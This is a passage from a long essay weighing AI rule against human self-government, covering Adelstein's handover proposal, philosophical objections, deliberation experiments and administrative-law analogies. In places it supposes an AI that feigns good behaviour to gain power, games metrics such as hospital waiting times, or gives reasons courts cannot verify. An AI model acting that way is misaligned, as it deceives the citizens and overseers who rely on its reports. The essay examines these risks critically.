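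The best reply to this came from an AI that one reader had asked to criticise the essay. It pointed out that learning about the poison does not change the drinker's ultimate aim, which is to stay alive. Moral reflection might change people's ultimate aims, and it is much less clear that they have reason to adopt new ones. Adelstein can say that objective moral truths would bind us whether or not we cared about them. That is a respectable view, but many philosophers reject it, and it is a large assumption to build into a constitution.

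### What the three worlds are worth

Adelstein is willing to accept so much disruption because he thinks most of the value of the future is at stake. He describes three ways things could go:

1. In an optimal world, civilisation uses its resources according to the right values.
2. In a compromise world, it follows a fair compromise among reasonable moral views.
3. In an unguided world, nobody steers by any moral view in particular, and things go on more or less as they do now.

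He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. He thinks a handover to reflective AIs, done correctly, would probably lead to the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and to the compromise if there are not. He expects an unguided world if people stay in charge.

The gaps are so large because moral theories disagree about what an ideal future would contain. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total welfare, even if it consists of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, an implication known as the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 10 and a trillion people each have a welfare of 1. A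 totalist scores that world at plus one trillion, while a critical-level theorist counts each life as a loss of 9 and scores it at minus nine trillion. A civilisation that filled the galaxy according to the wrong theory could therefore achieve almost none of the value possible, or make things worse than if it had never expanded.

If there is no right theory, Adelstein proposes that the AI act as if it answered to a parliament representing the views people would hold after ideal reflection. He imagines one with 50% totalists, 20% critical-level theorists and 30% who hold a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. He admits it is unclear how good the result would look to each party. The differences described above are so wide that a compromise might disappoint all of them, and they have no common unit in which to bargain.

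The chance of success needed to justify a handover depends heavily on Adelstein's guesses. Suppose a handover either succeeds and brings about the optimal world, or fails and leaves nothing of value. With the unguided world at 1 out of 100, handing over has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above 1%. If the best available outcome is the compromise world, the chance must be above 10%. Adelstein does not recommend such a gamble and wants strong evidence of alignment first, but his numbers would support it. Now suppose each world is worth half as much as the one above it, giving scores of 100, 50 and 25. The chance of success must then be above 25% if success brings the optimal world, or above 50% if it brings the compromise. Even with Adelstein's original scores, the chance must be slightly above 50% if failure could be as bad as the optimal world is good, for instance because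 it filled space with suffering.

No one has measured any of these quantities. Adelstein relies partly on Forethought's *Better Futures*, an essay series whose numbers are illustrative. In one example, humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, but then achieves only 1% of what it could have. That shortfall is almost 10,000 times as large a problem as the risk of a future with almost no value. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 1% figure. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous human civilisation would already be most of the way to a very good future would use a much higher figure.

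The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. If people can hand over power later, when they have better tests, then by waiting they lose only what goes wrong in the meantime. Adelstein agrees that early handovers would be dangerous, and says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over power, not when. But he worries that measures meant to delay a handover could end up preventing it.

### Six conditions for a handover

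Adelstein would not give power to any AI that exists today. Before people hand over most critical decisions, he wants them to check that the AIs meet six conditions:

1. They are aligned. The evidence could be consistently good behaviour in important situations where they had the option to misbehave, or research that reveals their motives from their internal workings.
2. They are good at philosophy, want to find moral truths, sometimes hold moral views that people don't hold, and change their minds in response to new evidence.
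3. They do not want to fix their current values permanently.
4. They are coherent, with preferences that stay stable unless they find good reasons to change them.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, which for most public decisions means vastly more intelligent than us.
6. They have a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with them.

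He also suggests requiring AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan, and keeping a legal way for people to take power back if the handover comes early.

The conditions are demanding, and many opponents of AI rule would be glad if companies met them for far less ambitious uses. The second condition is the hardest to check. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans at philosophy. But moral philosophy has nothing like a mathematical proof, which people can often check even when they could not have found it themselves. In the comments on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the former cryptography researcher Wei Dai argued that people can currently judge progress on such questions only by how convincing it looks to them. Learning what convinces people might be easier for an AI than making real progress.

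AIs could help with the testing, for example by designing exams for one another. When Adelstein discussed the essay on a podcast, his host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough, according to Forethought's summary. They also discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy. Adelstein says we could find out whether an AI's values are objectively right by asking it, but only once we have some assurance that it is a good philosopher.

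The trial period faces Plato's problem of telling a true king from a tyrant, because an AI that wanted power for itself would also have good reason to run a company well. Adelstein is surprisingly unworried by this, and says that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. His point is that alignment is no objection in principle to a handover, and he is right, but that is less helpful to a parliament that has to vote on a handover in its next session.

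It is also unclear whether anyone would get to apply the conditions. Adelstein thinks a good handover could happen gradually, the way each generation takes over from the last without a formal transfer. He expects some definite decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system, and people could check the conditions then. But AIs can gain a lot of influence before those decisions. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, which MacAskill wrote with his colleague Tom Davidson, predicts that AIs will draft legislation, advise political leaders and run fully automated organisations, even if people remain partly in the loop. By the time legislators debate a formal handover, an AI may have written the bill and briefed both sides. As a fallback, Adelstein proposes giving AIs good characters well in advance, but that returns the decision to the few people who design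 them.

### Whether people would lose their say

Adelstein responds to the charge that AI rule would disenfranchise people by arguing that we already hand over power. He notes that voters elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, that children cannot vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. He finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of its results, though he says he can't go through the literature on the question.

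The comparison with representatives fits some kinds of AI rule, such as the elected "President Claude" mentioned in the podcast summary, whom voters could presumably replace at the next election. It fits badly once the AI's decisions are final, because representatives have to face the voters again and live under the laws they pass. The comparison with children then fits badly too, because children grow up and get the vote. The cancer example is about how to reach a goal that everyone shares, and Dahl also wanted experts "on tap" for that part of government.

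If democracy matters only for its results, these differences matter only if they make the results worse. But people may also have a claim to a say in the laws that bind them. Better results could outweigh that claim but would not cancel it.

Adelstein thinks the benefits to digital minds would easily outweigh people's loss of the vote. He takes from *Superintelligence* an estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns readers not to take the number too literally. He concludes that AI rule would benefit at least billions of beings for every person who lost the vote. This argument requires that digital minds can have experiences, that somebody creates enormous numbers of them, and that AIs treat them much better than people would. To those who doubt that digital minds can have experiences, Adelstein replies that even a small probability is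 enough when the numbers are so large. But numbers that large outweigh almost anything, so the same calculation would seem to justify taking people's homes or lives if that made a good handover slightly more likely. Most people who believe in rights will want to limit this reasoning, and they may not accept it even as grounds for taking away the vote.

His more interesting reply is that AIs could gain power through democracy. If digital minds have interests, liberal principles might entitle them to political rights, and they could soon outnumber us. AIs would then make nearly all decisions without anyone abolishing elections. Keeping humans in charge would require denying the vote to most of the population.

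Unlike the argument about wisdom, this one would give AIs power because they can be harmed, as other citizens can. Ordinary voters don't have to pass six tests before they vote, so on this argument AIs wouldn't have to either. It also provides no reason to give power to an AI that is very wise but has no experiences.

One reader also raised a practical objection in the replies at Forethought, arguing that whoever controls the AIs could mass-produce voters. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that could run 51 million copies of its model would have a majority. Adelstein answered that he favours handing over only to smart, reflective and virtuous AIs, and that AIs controlled by a corporation would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous to win the public's trust, then use its access to their minds to take control of them. The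 reader's argument is stronger, because being virtuous does not protect an AI from someone who can rewrite it.

Another reader doubted that people would feel any difference between a single enlightened AI despot and a republic where 99% of voters were AIs. Someone replied that one person already has almost no influence in any large democracy. That is true, but groups such as farmers or pensioners can still swing elections, whereas all of humanity would make up only 1% of voters in the AI republic.

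MacAskill is more cautious about AI rights than Adelstein. In *How to Make the Future Better* he writes that we are not yet wise enough to know what rights AIs should get. He recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements that helped get other countries to join. Expiry dates could work for many rules about AI, but probably not for the vote, since a digital majority would have to agree to let its own voting rights lapse.

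In his last reply, Adelstein proposes dividing the universe between humans and AIs. Humans would keep unrestricted control of the solar system, and AIs would direct the resources everywhere else toward whatever is morally best. Most people care mainly about what happens near home, so both sides could get most of what they want. He accepts that people might go on making serious moral mistakes in their own region, but thinks the division is worth it. MacAskill would prefer to delay decisions about who gets what in space, because they could shape the future for a very long time.

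The division answers the charge of disenfranchisement quite well, but it concedes most of what was in dispute. Every decision governments make today concerns the solar system, so if people keep control of it, they will still set taxes, pass laws and decide whether to go to war, while AIs govern places nobody has visited. Adelstein's enormous estimates of value would then support AI control of distant galaxies. They would support AI rule on Earth only if human government here threatened the future of those galaxies, for example by starting a war that ended civilisation. To argue that an AI should set next year's budget, he would have to rely on its virtue, competence and speed, and on humanity's record of moral error.

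### AI compared with today's leaders

A more practical argument compares AI with the people who now hold office. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an earlier essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that government leaders are still severely lacking after decades of research on organisations and human decision-making, and that better voting systems are unlikely to make much difference worldwide in the next 20 years. In December 2025 Will Aldred, another contributor to the discussion of *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that an advanced AI could be much better than any current political leader on all the traits we would want in one, such as honesty, lack of self-interest and skill at making policy. He was addressing MacAskill and Dai, and presented this as a claim that all three of them would probably accept.

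The comparison is useful because it shows that an AI does not have to be Aristotle's god among men to improve on a corrupt and lazy minister. But it compares a hypothetical AI with real politicians, and a hypothetical politician would also look better than most real ones. A fairer comparison would use the AIs that companies and governments are likely to put in charge. In the same discussion, Dai asked whether anybody knew what Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy. Aldred did not conclude that AI should take over soon, and he agreed with Dai that the best course would be to pause AI development.

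MacAskill also wants to slow down, and has said he would like a pause when AI reaches roughly human level. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that people will hand more and more of their decisions to AI, but he did not recommend putting it in charge. He wants something between a wholly obedient tool and an AI so independent and trusted that we would willingly give it control of the world. It would have broadly helpful drives but no particular moral theory to promote. One goal he suggested giving AIs is a future in which power is widely distributed, people can reflect on what they want, and AIs are not in charge. An AI aligned with that goal would refuse to govern, even though Adelstein wants it to.

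### Policies that people vote for

Researchers have tested a small part of the claim that AI could be good at making policy. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had people play an online investment game in groups of four. Some players started with more money than others. Each decided how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players, modelled on real ones, to find a rule that would win a majority vote. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rule designed by humans, and voted for the one they preferred.

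The AI's rule beat a rule that gave everyone an equal share and one that paid players in proportion to what they put in. The AI's rule took account of how much each player could afford to put in, and it gave little to those who kept most of their money.

Koster and several of the same colleagues published a similar experiment in 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. Players received resources from a shared pool and could either keep them or return more than they received, so the pool shrank if too many people kept what they got. The researchers trained an AI to maximise the players' total gains. It learned to be more generous when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to people who did not return resources. Players gained more than under simpler rules, and in roughly equal amounts. The researchers then worked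 out what the AI was doing and wrote a version they could explain to the players. It performed about as well, and the players preferred it.

These games were far simpler than governing. The AI could see every contribution, which no tax office can do, and the researchers had already chosen its goal. The players also judged the rules for themselves, and in the 2022 experiment they voted between them. The results are good evidence that an AI can design a policy people will choose, but not that people would accept one they had no power to reject. The players in 2025 also seem to have cared about understanding a rule as well as about what it paid them.

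## The case for self-government with AI as adviser

Someone who wants AI to advise governments but not replace them can accept much of the case for AI rule. The AI might mean well, and it might forecast the effects of a pension reform better than any ministry. There are still four separate reasons to leave decisions to people. Knowing better may not give anyone the right to rule. People who live at the mercy of a superior power may not be free, even if that power is kind. People who decide nothing may lose the ability to decide. Finally, a government may be unable to justify its decisions to people who cannot understand them.

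### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people should have power over others because they know best. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because of their knowledge, and answers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Outside politics, people who take orders from an expert have usually agreed to do so, but as Estlund writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, most of us never consented to the government that rules us.

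Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) argues against the premise that authority belongs to whoever decides best. Estlund grants that some citizens are wiser than others, even about morality, and that they would do what they thought best for everyone. He calls rule by such people epistocracy. He objects that a government must be able to justify its authority in terms that nobody has a "qualified" objection to, and an objection can be qualified even if it is mistaken. Someone who rejects a constitution because it does not make him king has no qualified objection. But someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the pope does have it, so the pope's wisdom cannot justify ruling that person.

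Estlund tests this on Mill's proposal to give educated citizens more votes. He grants that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but argues that giving the educated extra votes might not lead to wiser government, because they may share some fault that cancels out the benefit. He imagines that the people who sought education were more racist than others and remained so afterwards. Similarly, an AI that passed every exam might have a bias that the exams did not cover. Citizens could reasonably suspect this, even if they turned out to be wrong.

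Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, replies that Estlund's objection does not block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. The objection relies on reasonable disagreement about who the experts are, and some such disagreements end. If an AI had forecast the effects of new laws better than anyone else for thirty years, doubting its forecasts might become as unreasonable as doubting the value of literacy. People could reasonably dispute its moral judgment for much longer, since accurate forecasts would not settle how many mining jobs a wilderness is worth. Estlund's argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep people in charge of aims than of technical decisions.

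Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks instead what gives incompetent people the right to rule. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence and finds the defendant guilty, and another that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should have to submit to such verdicts, even if they happen to be correct. Brennan concludes that any body that can take away someone's life, liberty or property by force must have competent members and make its decisions competently. He applies this to voters, since together they choose who runs the state. In a country of 50 million voters, each holds one fifty-millionth of the power over everyone else, and Brennan thinks we may ask what entitles any of them to even that share.

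Brennan also answers the charge of committing Estlund's fallacy. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he describes the fallacy as thinking that expertise is a sufficient reason for power. He needs only the weaker claim that incompetence is a reason to withhold power. He admits that restricting the vote to competent citizens would fail Estlund's test of acceptability and so be somewhat unjust, but he thinks letting everyone vote is worse.

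Brennan's principle gives AI rule only limited support because it sets a minimum standard. A rule against incompetent surgeons does not bar every surgeon except the best one. The principle counts against human governments only when they fall below that minimum standard, as they might when a cyberattack on the power grid is over in seconds. When there is more time, the principle seems to favour taking advice. He describes a doctor who prescribes a drug because a witch doctor read its name in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug is the right one. A cabinet that built a dam without consulting the best available forecasts would be open to a similar complaint, which it could avoid by consulting them.

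Amodei's post of November 2026 is another version of the argument from legitimacy. In the text that NDTV Profit printed, he recalls that supporters of autocracy since the ancient Greeks have promised better and faster decisions. He doubts the promise, but argues that even if it were true, we should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He is right, but this argument is only part of the case against autocracy.

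Amodei's "never" is easier to defend as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule. Even Mill made an exception for emergencies, and if human government were certain to lead to a nuclear war that an AI could prevent, few people would put legitimacy first. The principle also needs an explanation of why self-determination matters so much, which the post does not give.

### Freedom under a kind master

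Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the computers were the kindest owners. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit.

On a common view, you are free to do something if nobody stops you. Republican philosophers think it also matters whether somebody could stop you at will. Anyone who could do so dominates you, even if he never interferes. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment and nothing obliges him to consider what the horse wants.

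A state can interfere with its citizens without dominating them. A democratic state taxes its citizens and imprisons some of them, but they can contest its decisions in public and remove the people who made them. Sparrow calls this kind of power "hostage to reason". Rulers have to justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and if they fail, their power is checked, in the last resort by the citizens overthrowing them.

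Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and listened carefully would dominate them, because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. A guarantee that it would never want to harm us would not change this, since domination depends on what a ruler is able to do. To avoid dominating us, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People whose survival depended on a machine's will would always be guessing at its wishes, as many employees do with a boss who can ruin them on a whim.

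In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that all of this would count equally against God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in our choices at any time, and we could not overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist, but many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that he does.

Luck thinks we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could ever stop us for the right reasons. He imagines humanity, corrupted by luxury, setting out to destroy or enslave all other intelligent life in the galaxy. An AI that could never act against our interests would let us do it, while one that could overrule us would step in. The future in which the AI steps in is plainly better, although that AI dominates us. Luck also mentions parents, who have great power over their children and probably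 should, though he accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

The galactic example shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom from domination, but not that domination is harmless. The example also concerns protecting others from us. Someone could welcome an AI that stopped a massacre and still object to one that set the rate of income tax. The comparison with God is imperfect too, because we can decide whether to create an AI ruler, and a company could later change its character. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

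Sparrow's argument is a problem for people who want AI as an adviser, because an adviser able to seize power would dominate us just as a king would. Sparrow accepts this, and concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Anyone who wants the advice without the domination must therefore avoid what Kokotajlo calls a trust-handoff, as well as a decision-handoff.

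### What people lose when everything is managed for them

Mill supposes that the despot governs well and asks what would happen to everyone else. He argues that most people will not take the trouble to think unless they expect some practical result. If their opinions on public affairs can have no effect, they will stop forming them, or will know politics only the way people who have never handled a tool know mechanics. He expects their feelings to narrow as well, because people come to care about things by acting for them, and a person with nothing to do for his country will not care for it.

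Mill even thinks that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because comfort weakens people's will to resist. He claims that the emperor Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his more hateful successor, Tiberius.

Mill's evidence for this is thin. Much of it is Roman history, and the rest relies on a contrast with supposedly stagnant "Oriental" peoples, a Victorian prejudice. Mill also compares despotism with a kind of active citizenship that is rare in modern democracies. Someone who votes every four years, and takes five hours to decide how, spends little more than an hour a year on national politics. That person would not lose much exercise if elections stopped. Councillors, campaigners and union officials would lose more, as would anyone who might have become one.

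Other activities could replace some of what they lost. Private life would still require judgment, though Mill thought it did so only "within a certain narrow range of ideas". This seems unfair to people who run a small firm or care for a parent with dementia, since they make hard decisions that affect others for years. But self-government depends on reaching agreement with strangers who want different things, and private life gives less practice in that.

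Local politics and voluntary work do give that practice. Residents of a town who must choose between a new school and a new road have to argue, compromise and live with the result. Members of a tenants' association or a sports club have to settle quarrels about money with people they may dislike. Mill partly concedes the point when he says that a despot who keeps most power in reserve, and so leaves local affairs to the people, would remove a considerable part of the evils of despotism.

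Such an arrangement would be hard to keep stable, however. If an AI would set the national budget better than people do, it would probably also choose better between the school and the road. A ruler that left the choice to the town would be accepting a worse decision so that people could practise governing themselves. That may be sensible, because a badly placed school does far less damage than a lost war, but the townspeople would know that the ruler could take the choice back at any time. Mill observes that any education which makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. Townspeople who had become good at governing themselves would probably also ask why they could not govern the country.

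Local and voluntary work could therefore preserve much of the ability that Mill feared people would lose, and probably some of the wish to use it. His argument supports leaving people some important decisions more strongly than it supports leaving them every national one. It also applies to advice, because an adviser that did all the thinking and gave only a conclusion would give people little more mental exercise than a despot does.

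### Decisions that people cannot follow

The argument from intelligibility applies even to simple computer systems that could never seize power. John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. Many critics of such systems worry about privacy, but Danaher is more concerned that people will not understand how the systems reach their results. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

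Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without directions from the computer. This does little harm in a warehouse, but it is more serious when an algorithm chooses whom the state investigates for tax evasion. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors the system uses, not just be told that it picks out likely evaders.

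He does not want to scrap these systems. They could help understaffed tax offices collect money for public services, and a well-designed one might be less prejudiced than a police officer. He looks for ways to keep the benefits without the opacity, such as a legal right to human review, but thinks none is enough by itself. Human review, for example, would leave citizens dependent on specialists if only specialists could do it.

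No citizen understands everything that a modern government does, and we already rely on economists and engineers to explain it. Danaher calls this a compromise that we should improve on if we can. But no government in history has met the standard that everyone should understand every decision. A more realistic standard is that citizens can find somebody they trust, such as an economist who works for the opposition, who can check the government's reasons.

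A superintelligent ruler might fail even this standard. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A judge's opinion may run to 200 pages, but a patient reader can follow it. Rost calls an AI's reasoning opaque if we lack the tools to see it, and incomprehensible if we could see every step and still not follow. Better research may solve opacity, but if the reasoning is incomprehensible, the opposition's economist cannot help us.

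Rost tests this on an imaginary AI that has authority over a limited field, can be overruled, and at least tries to do its job. Human institutions have several checks, and one can compensate when another fails. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, Rost expects the checks to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers being able to judge its work for themselves. Critics might object that standards designed for human rulers were bound to produce this verdict, but Rost replies that existing institutions do well by some of the same standards and badly by others.

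The best reply is that people can judge a ruler by results. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people to do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, as long as they can assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of rule by AI, but sees two difficulties. When an AI has changed a whole economy, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. The AI may also be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. For example, it could reduce average hospital waiting times by treating minor complaints first. An aligned AI would not do this to deceive anyone, but citizens would still need to know why the average had fallen.

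An AI might also discover a policy through reasoning that nobody could follow, then justify it in a way that people could check. Rost expects that an AI limited to reasoning we can understand would lose its advantage. The 2025 experiment on shared resources is a small piece of evidence against this, because the simplified rule that researchers could explain to the players worked about as well as the AI's own. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of monetary policy. If it were, the argument from intelligibility would be a much weaker objection to AI rule, because the AI could explain its decisions to the people it governed.

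### What AI advice might look like

Amodei defended himself by pointing to a passage in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI that helps citizens find common ground and resolve conflicts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested something close to this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a mediator from large language models and ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

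The participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One part of the machine then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The machine combined these rankings in a simulated election that gave every member equal weight. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

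To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

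People also agreed more after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The machine still gave weight to minority views. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

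Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that groups had simply followed a slant in the machine's statements. But a shift like the one on asylum would be enough to reverse a referendum result. Whoever controlled a mediator that the whole country used would have great power, even if the mediator never decided anything.

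The machine had no special knowledge and did not check facts, and the online assembly left out the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The groups' statements also had no effect on the law, and people may be less willing to compromise when their own taxes or homes are at stake. A later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little research on how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM response to the experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. People who write to a machine in private may reach agreement without getting to know their opponents.

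A more complete adviser would combine mediation with expert knowledge. In a debate about asylum, for example, an AI might forecast the effects of three possible laws and state how uncertain each forecast was. Human experts and AIs from other companies could then challenge the forecasts in front of an assembly of citizens. The assembly would discuss the options with a mediator's help before parliament voted. Mill would have reason to like this, since the citizens would do much of the thinking.

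### When people always follow the advice

A parliament that followed an AI's recommendation on all 100 bills in a session would resemble Kokotajlo's child king with a Grand Vizier, even though nobody had voted to hand over power.

Danaher used the example of chess, where for some years after computers had overtaken the best human players, teams of people and computers played better than either did alone. Teams that deferred more to the computer did better, and the people who understood chess best were not in the best teams because they were too inclined to second-guess it. Danaher concluded that a partnership with AI might speed up the loss of human control. A parliament that wanted good results might likewise find that its own contributions made them worse.

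A parliament that accepted 100 good recommendations from an AI would still govern if it had chosen the aims and would have noticed a bad recommendation. Similarly, a driver who takes every turn a navigation system suggests still decides where to go, and would refuse to drive into a river. But the parliament may become worse at noticing bad recommendations over time, as its members and their staff get out of practice.

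Adelstein fears the opposite, that voters will ignore an AI's advice when it is morally unwelcome. Both predictions could come true if people deferred to the AI on technical matters and made up their own minds about values. That would be a serious problem if Adelstein is right about how much is at stake in our moral mistakes, but it would be close to the division of labour most supporters of self-government want.

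But technical advice and moral decisions are often hard to separate. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Judges could treat the score as advice because they could form their own view, and later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers. With a program far more accurate than any judge, a judge who released someone against its advice would have to explain that decision if the person then killed somebody. Following the program would always be safer for the judge's career, so its advice could come to settle most sentences without any change in the law.

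Better procedures would help. In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, people wrote down their opinions before seeing the AI's output, and legislators could do the same. A government could ask an AI to set out several options and their drawbacks without recommending one, although the AI would still influence the result by choosing which options to list. It could also use competing advisers, each with a reason to point out the others' mistakes. Danaher considers giving every citizen a personal AI to explain what official systems are doing, but notes that most people could not build their own and would depend on whoever supplied it.

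All these measures rely on people being able to recognise a mistake once someone points it out. This is realistic for a sentencing decision or a pension reform, where a good critic can show which assumption is wrong. If two superintelligent advisers disagreed about something no human could follow, parliament could choose between them only by their records or at random. It would still have the legal right to refuse both, but its members would not have judged the question for themselves.

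## The case for limited delegation under law

Parliaments routinely give power to people who know more than they do. Few legislators could work out a safe dose for a new drug or a safe level of lead in drinking water, so parliaments create an agency, tell it roughly what to achieve and leave the details to its scientists. People who favour limited delegation think an AI could hold public power on similar terms, subject to veto and recall. They hope to gain much of the AI's skill and speed without giving it the final say over everything. Whether this would work depends on whether the limits that restrain a human agency would also restrain something far more able.

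### How legislatures control experts

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs government agencies. He argues that agencies and advanced AIs raise the same two difficulties. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it. It may also drift from its purpose, for example by coming to serve the industry it regulates. Legislators who intervened in every technical decision would lose the benefit of the agency's expertise, but if they never intervened, they would have no protection against drift.

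American law controls delegated power partly by limiting the mandate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has to be very explicit when delegating a question of major importance. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them.

Agencies must also give their true reasons for a decision, and may not invent better ones afterwards. Judges often can't tell whether a technical decision is right, but they can check that the agency gave reasons and considered the evidence. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. In a leading case from 1983, the road safety agency had scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that carmakers would fit belts people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because the agency had never considered requiring airbags,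 which the judges could see without knowing how many lives airbags save.

Finally, an agency making a rule usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Caputo values this because it adds legitimacy and because the people affected often have local knowledge that the agency lacks. In 1977 a federal court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked whitefish, partly because the regulators had not answered a warning that the required heating would make the fish unsaleable.

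Caputo's proposals for AI are modest, and all concern the governance of AI itself. An AI might work out how dangerous a new model has to look before its developer must test it fully, with an accountable person accepting or rejecting the answer. It might also assign a company's limited number of safety testers, with people approving any large shift. He suggests that some decisions may need to stay largely with people, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI. He calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law often does not fit the problems of AI, so applying his analysis to taxes or pensions goes well beyond his argument.

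### When the agency is far abler than the court

The legal tools most likely to survive require a judge only to notice something obvious. A judge who knows nothing about rivers can still see that an AI in charge of flood defences has started setting school fees. Broad purposes are harder to enforce, because an AI ordered to protect the public from flooding might argue, persuasively and sincerely, that it needs control of housing, farming and the tax system. One remedy, suggested by the 2024 ruling, is never to give the AI the final word on how far its own authority extends. A judge who cannot answer the AI's argument can still refuse the extra powers and send the question to parliament.

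Hard look review would lose much more of its value. It works because bad decisions by human officials tend to leave traces in the record. A lazy agency skips some of the evidence, and a captured one leaves out the option that industry dislikes. A superintelligent AI would leave few such gaps. Its file would cover airbags, seat belts and many other options, with a good answer to every objection, whether the decision was excellent or subtly wrong. Courts would still catch careless work by weaker AIs, but a very able AI would nearly always pass, so a court would learn little from the result.

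The duty to give true reasons could become stronger or weaker when the official is an AI. Caputo hopes that research into how AIs work internally, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out before they answer, could give courts a better guarantee that the stated reasons are true than they have with human officials. If he is right, a court could compare an AI's official reasons with its actual ones, which no judge can do with a civil servant. Otherwise the duty would be almost impossible to enforce, because the court would have to tell a true reason from a false one written by an AI much more capable than its judges.

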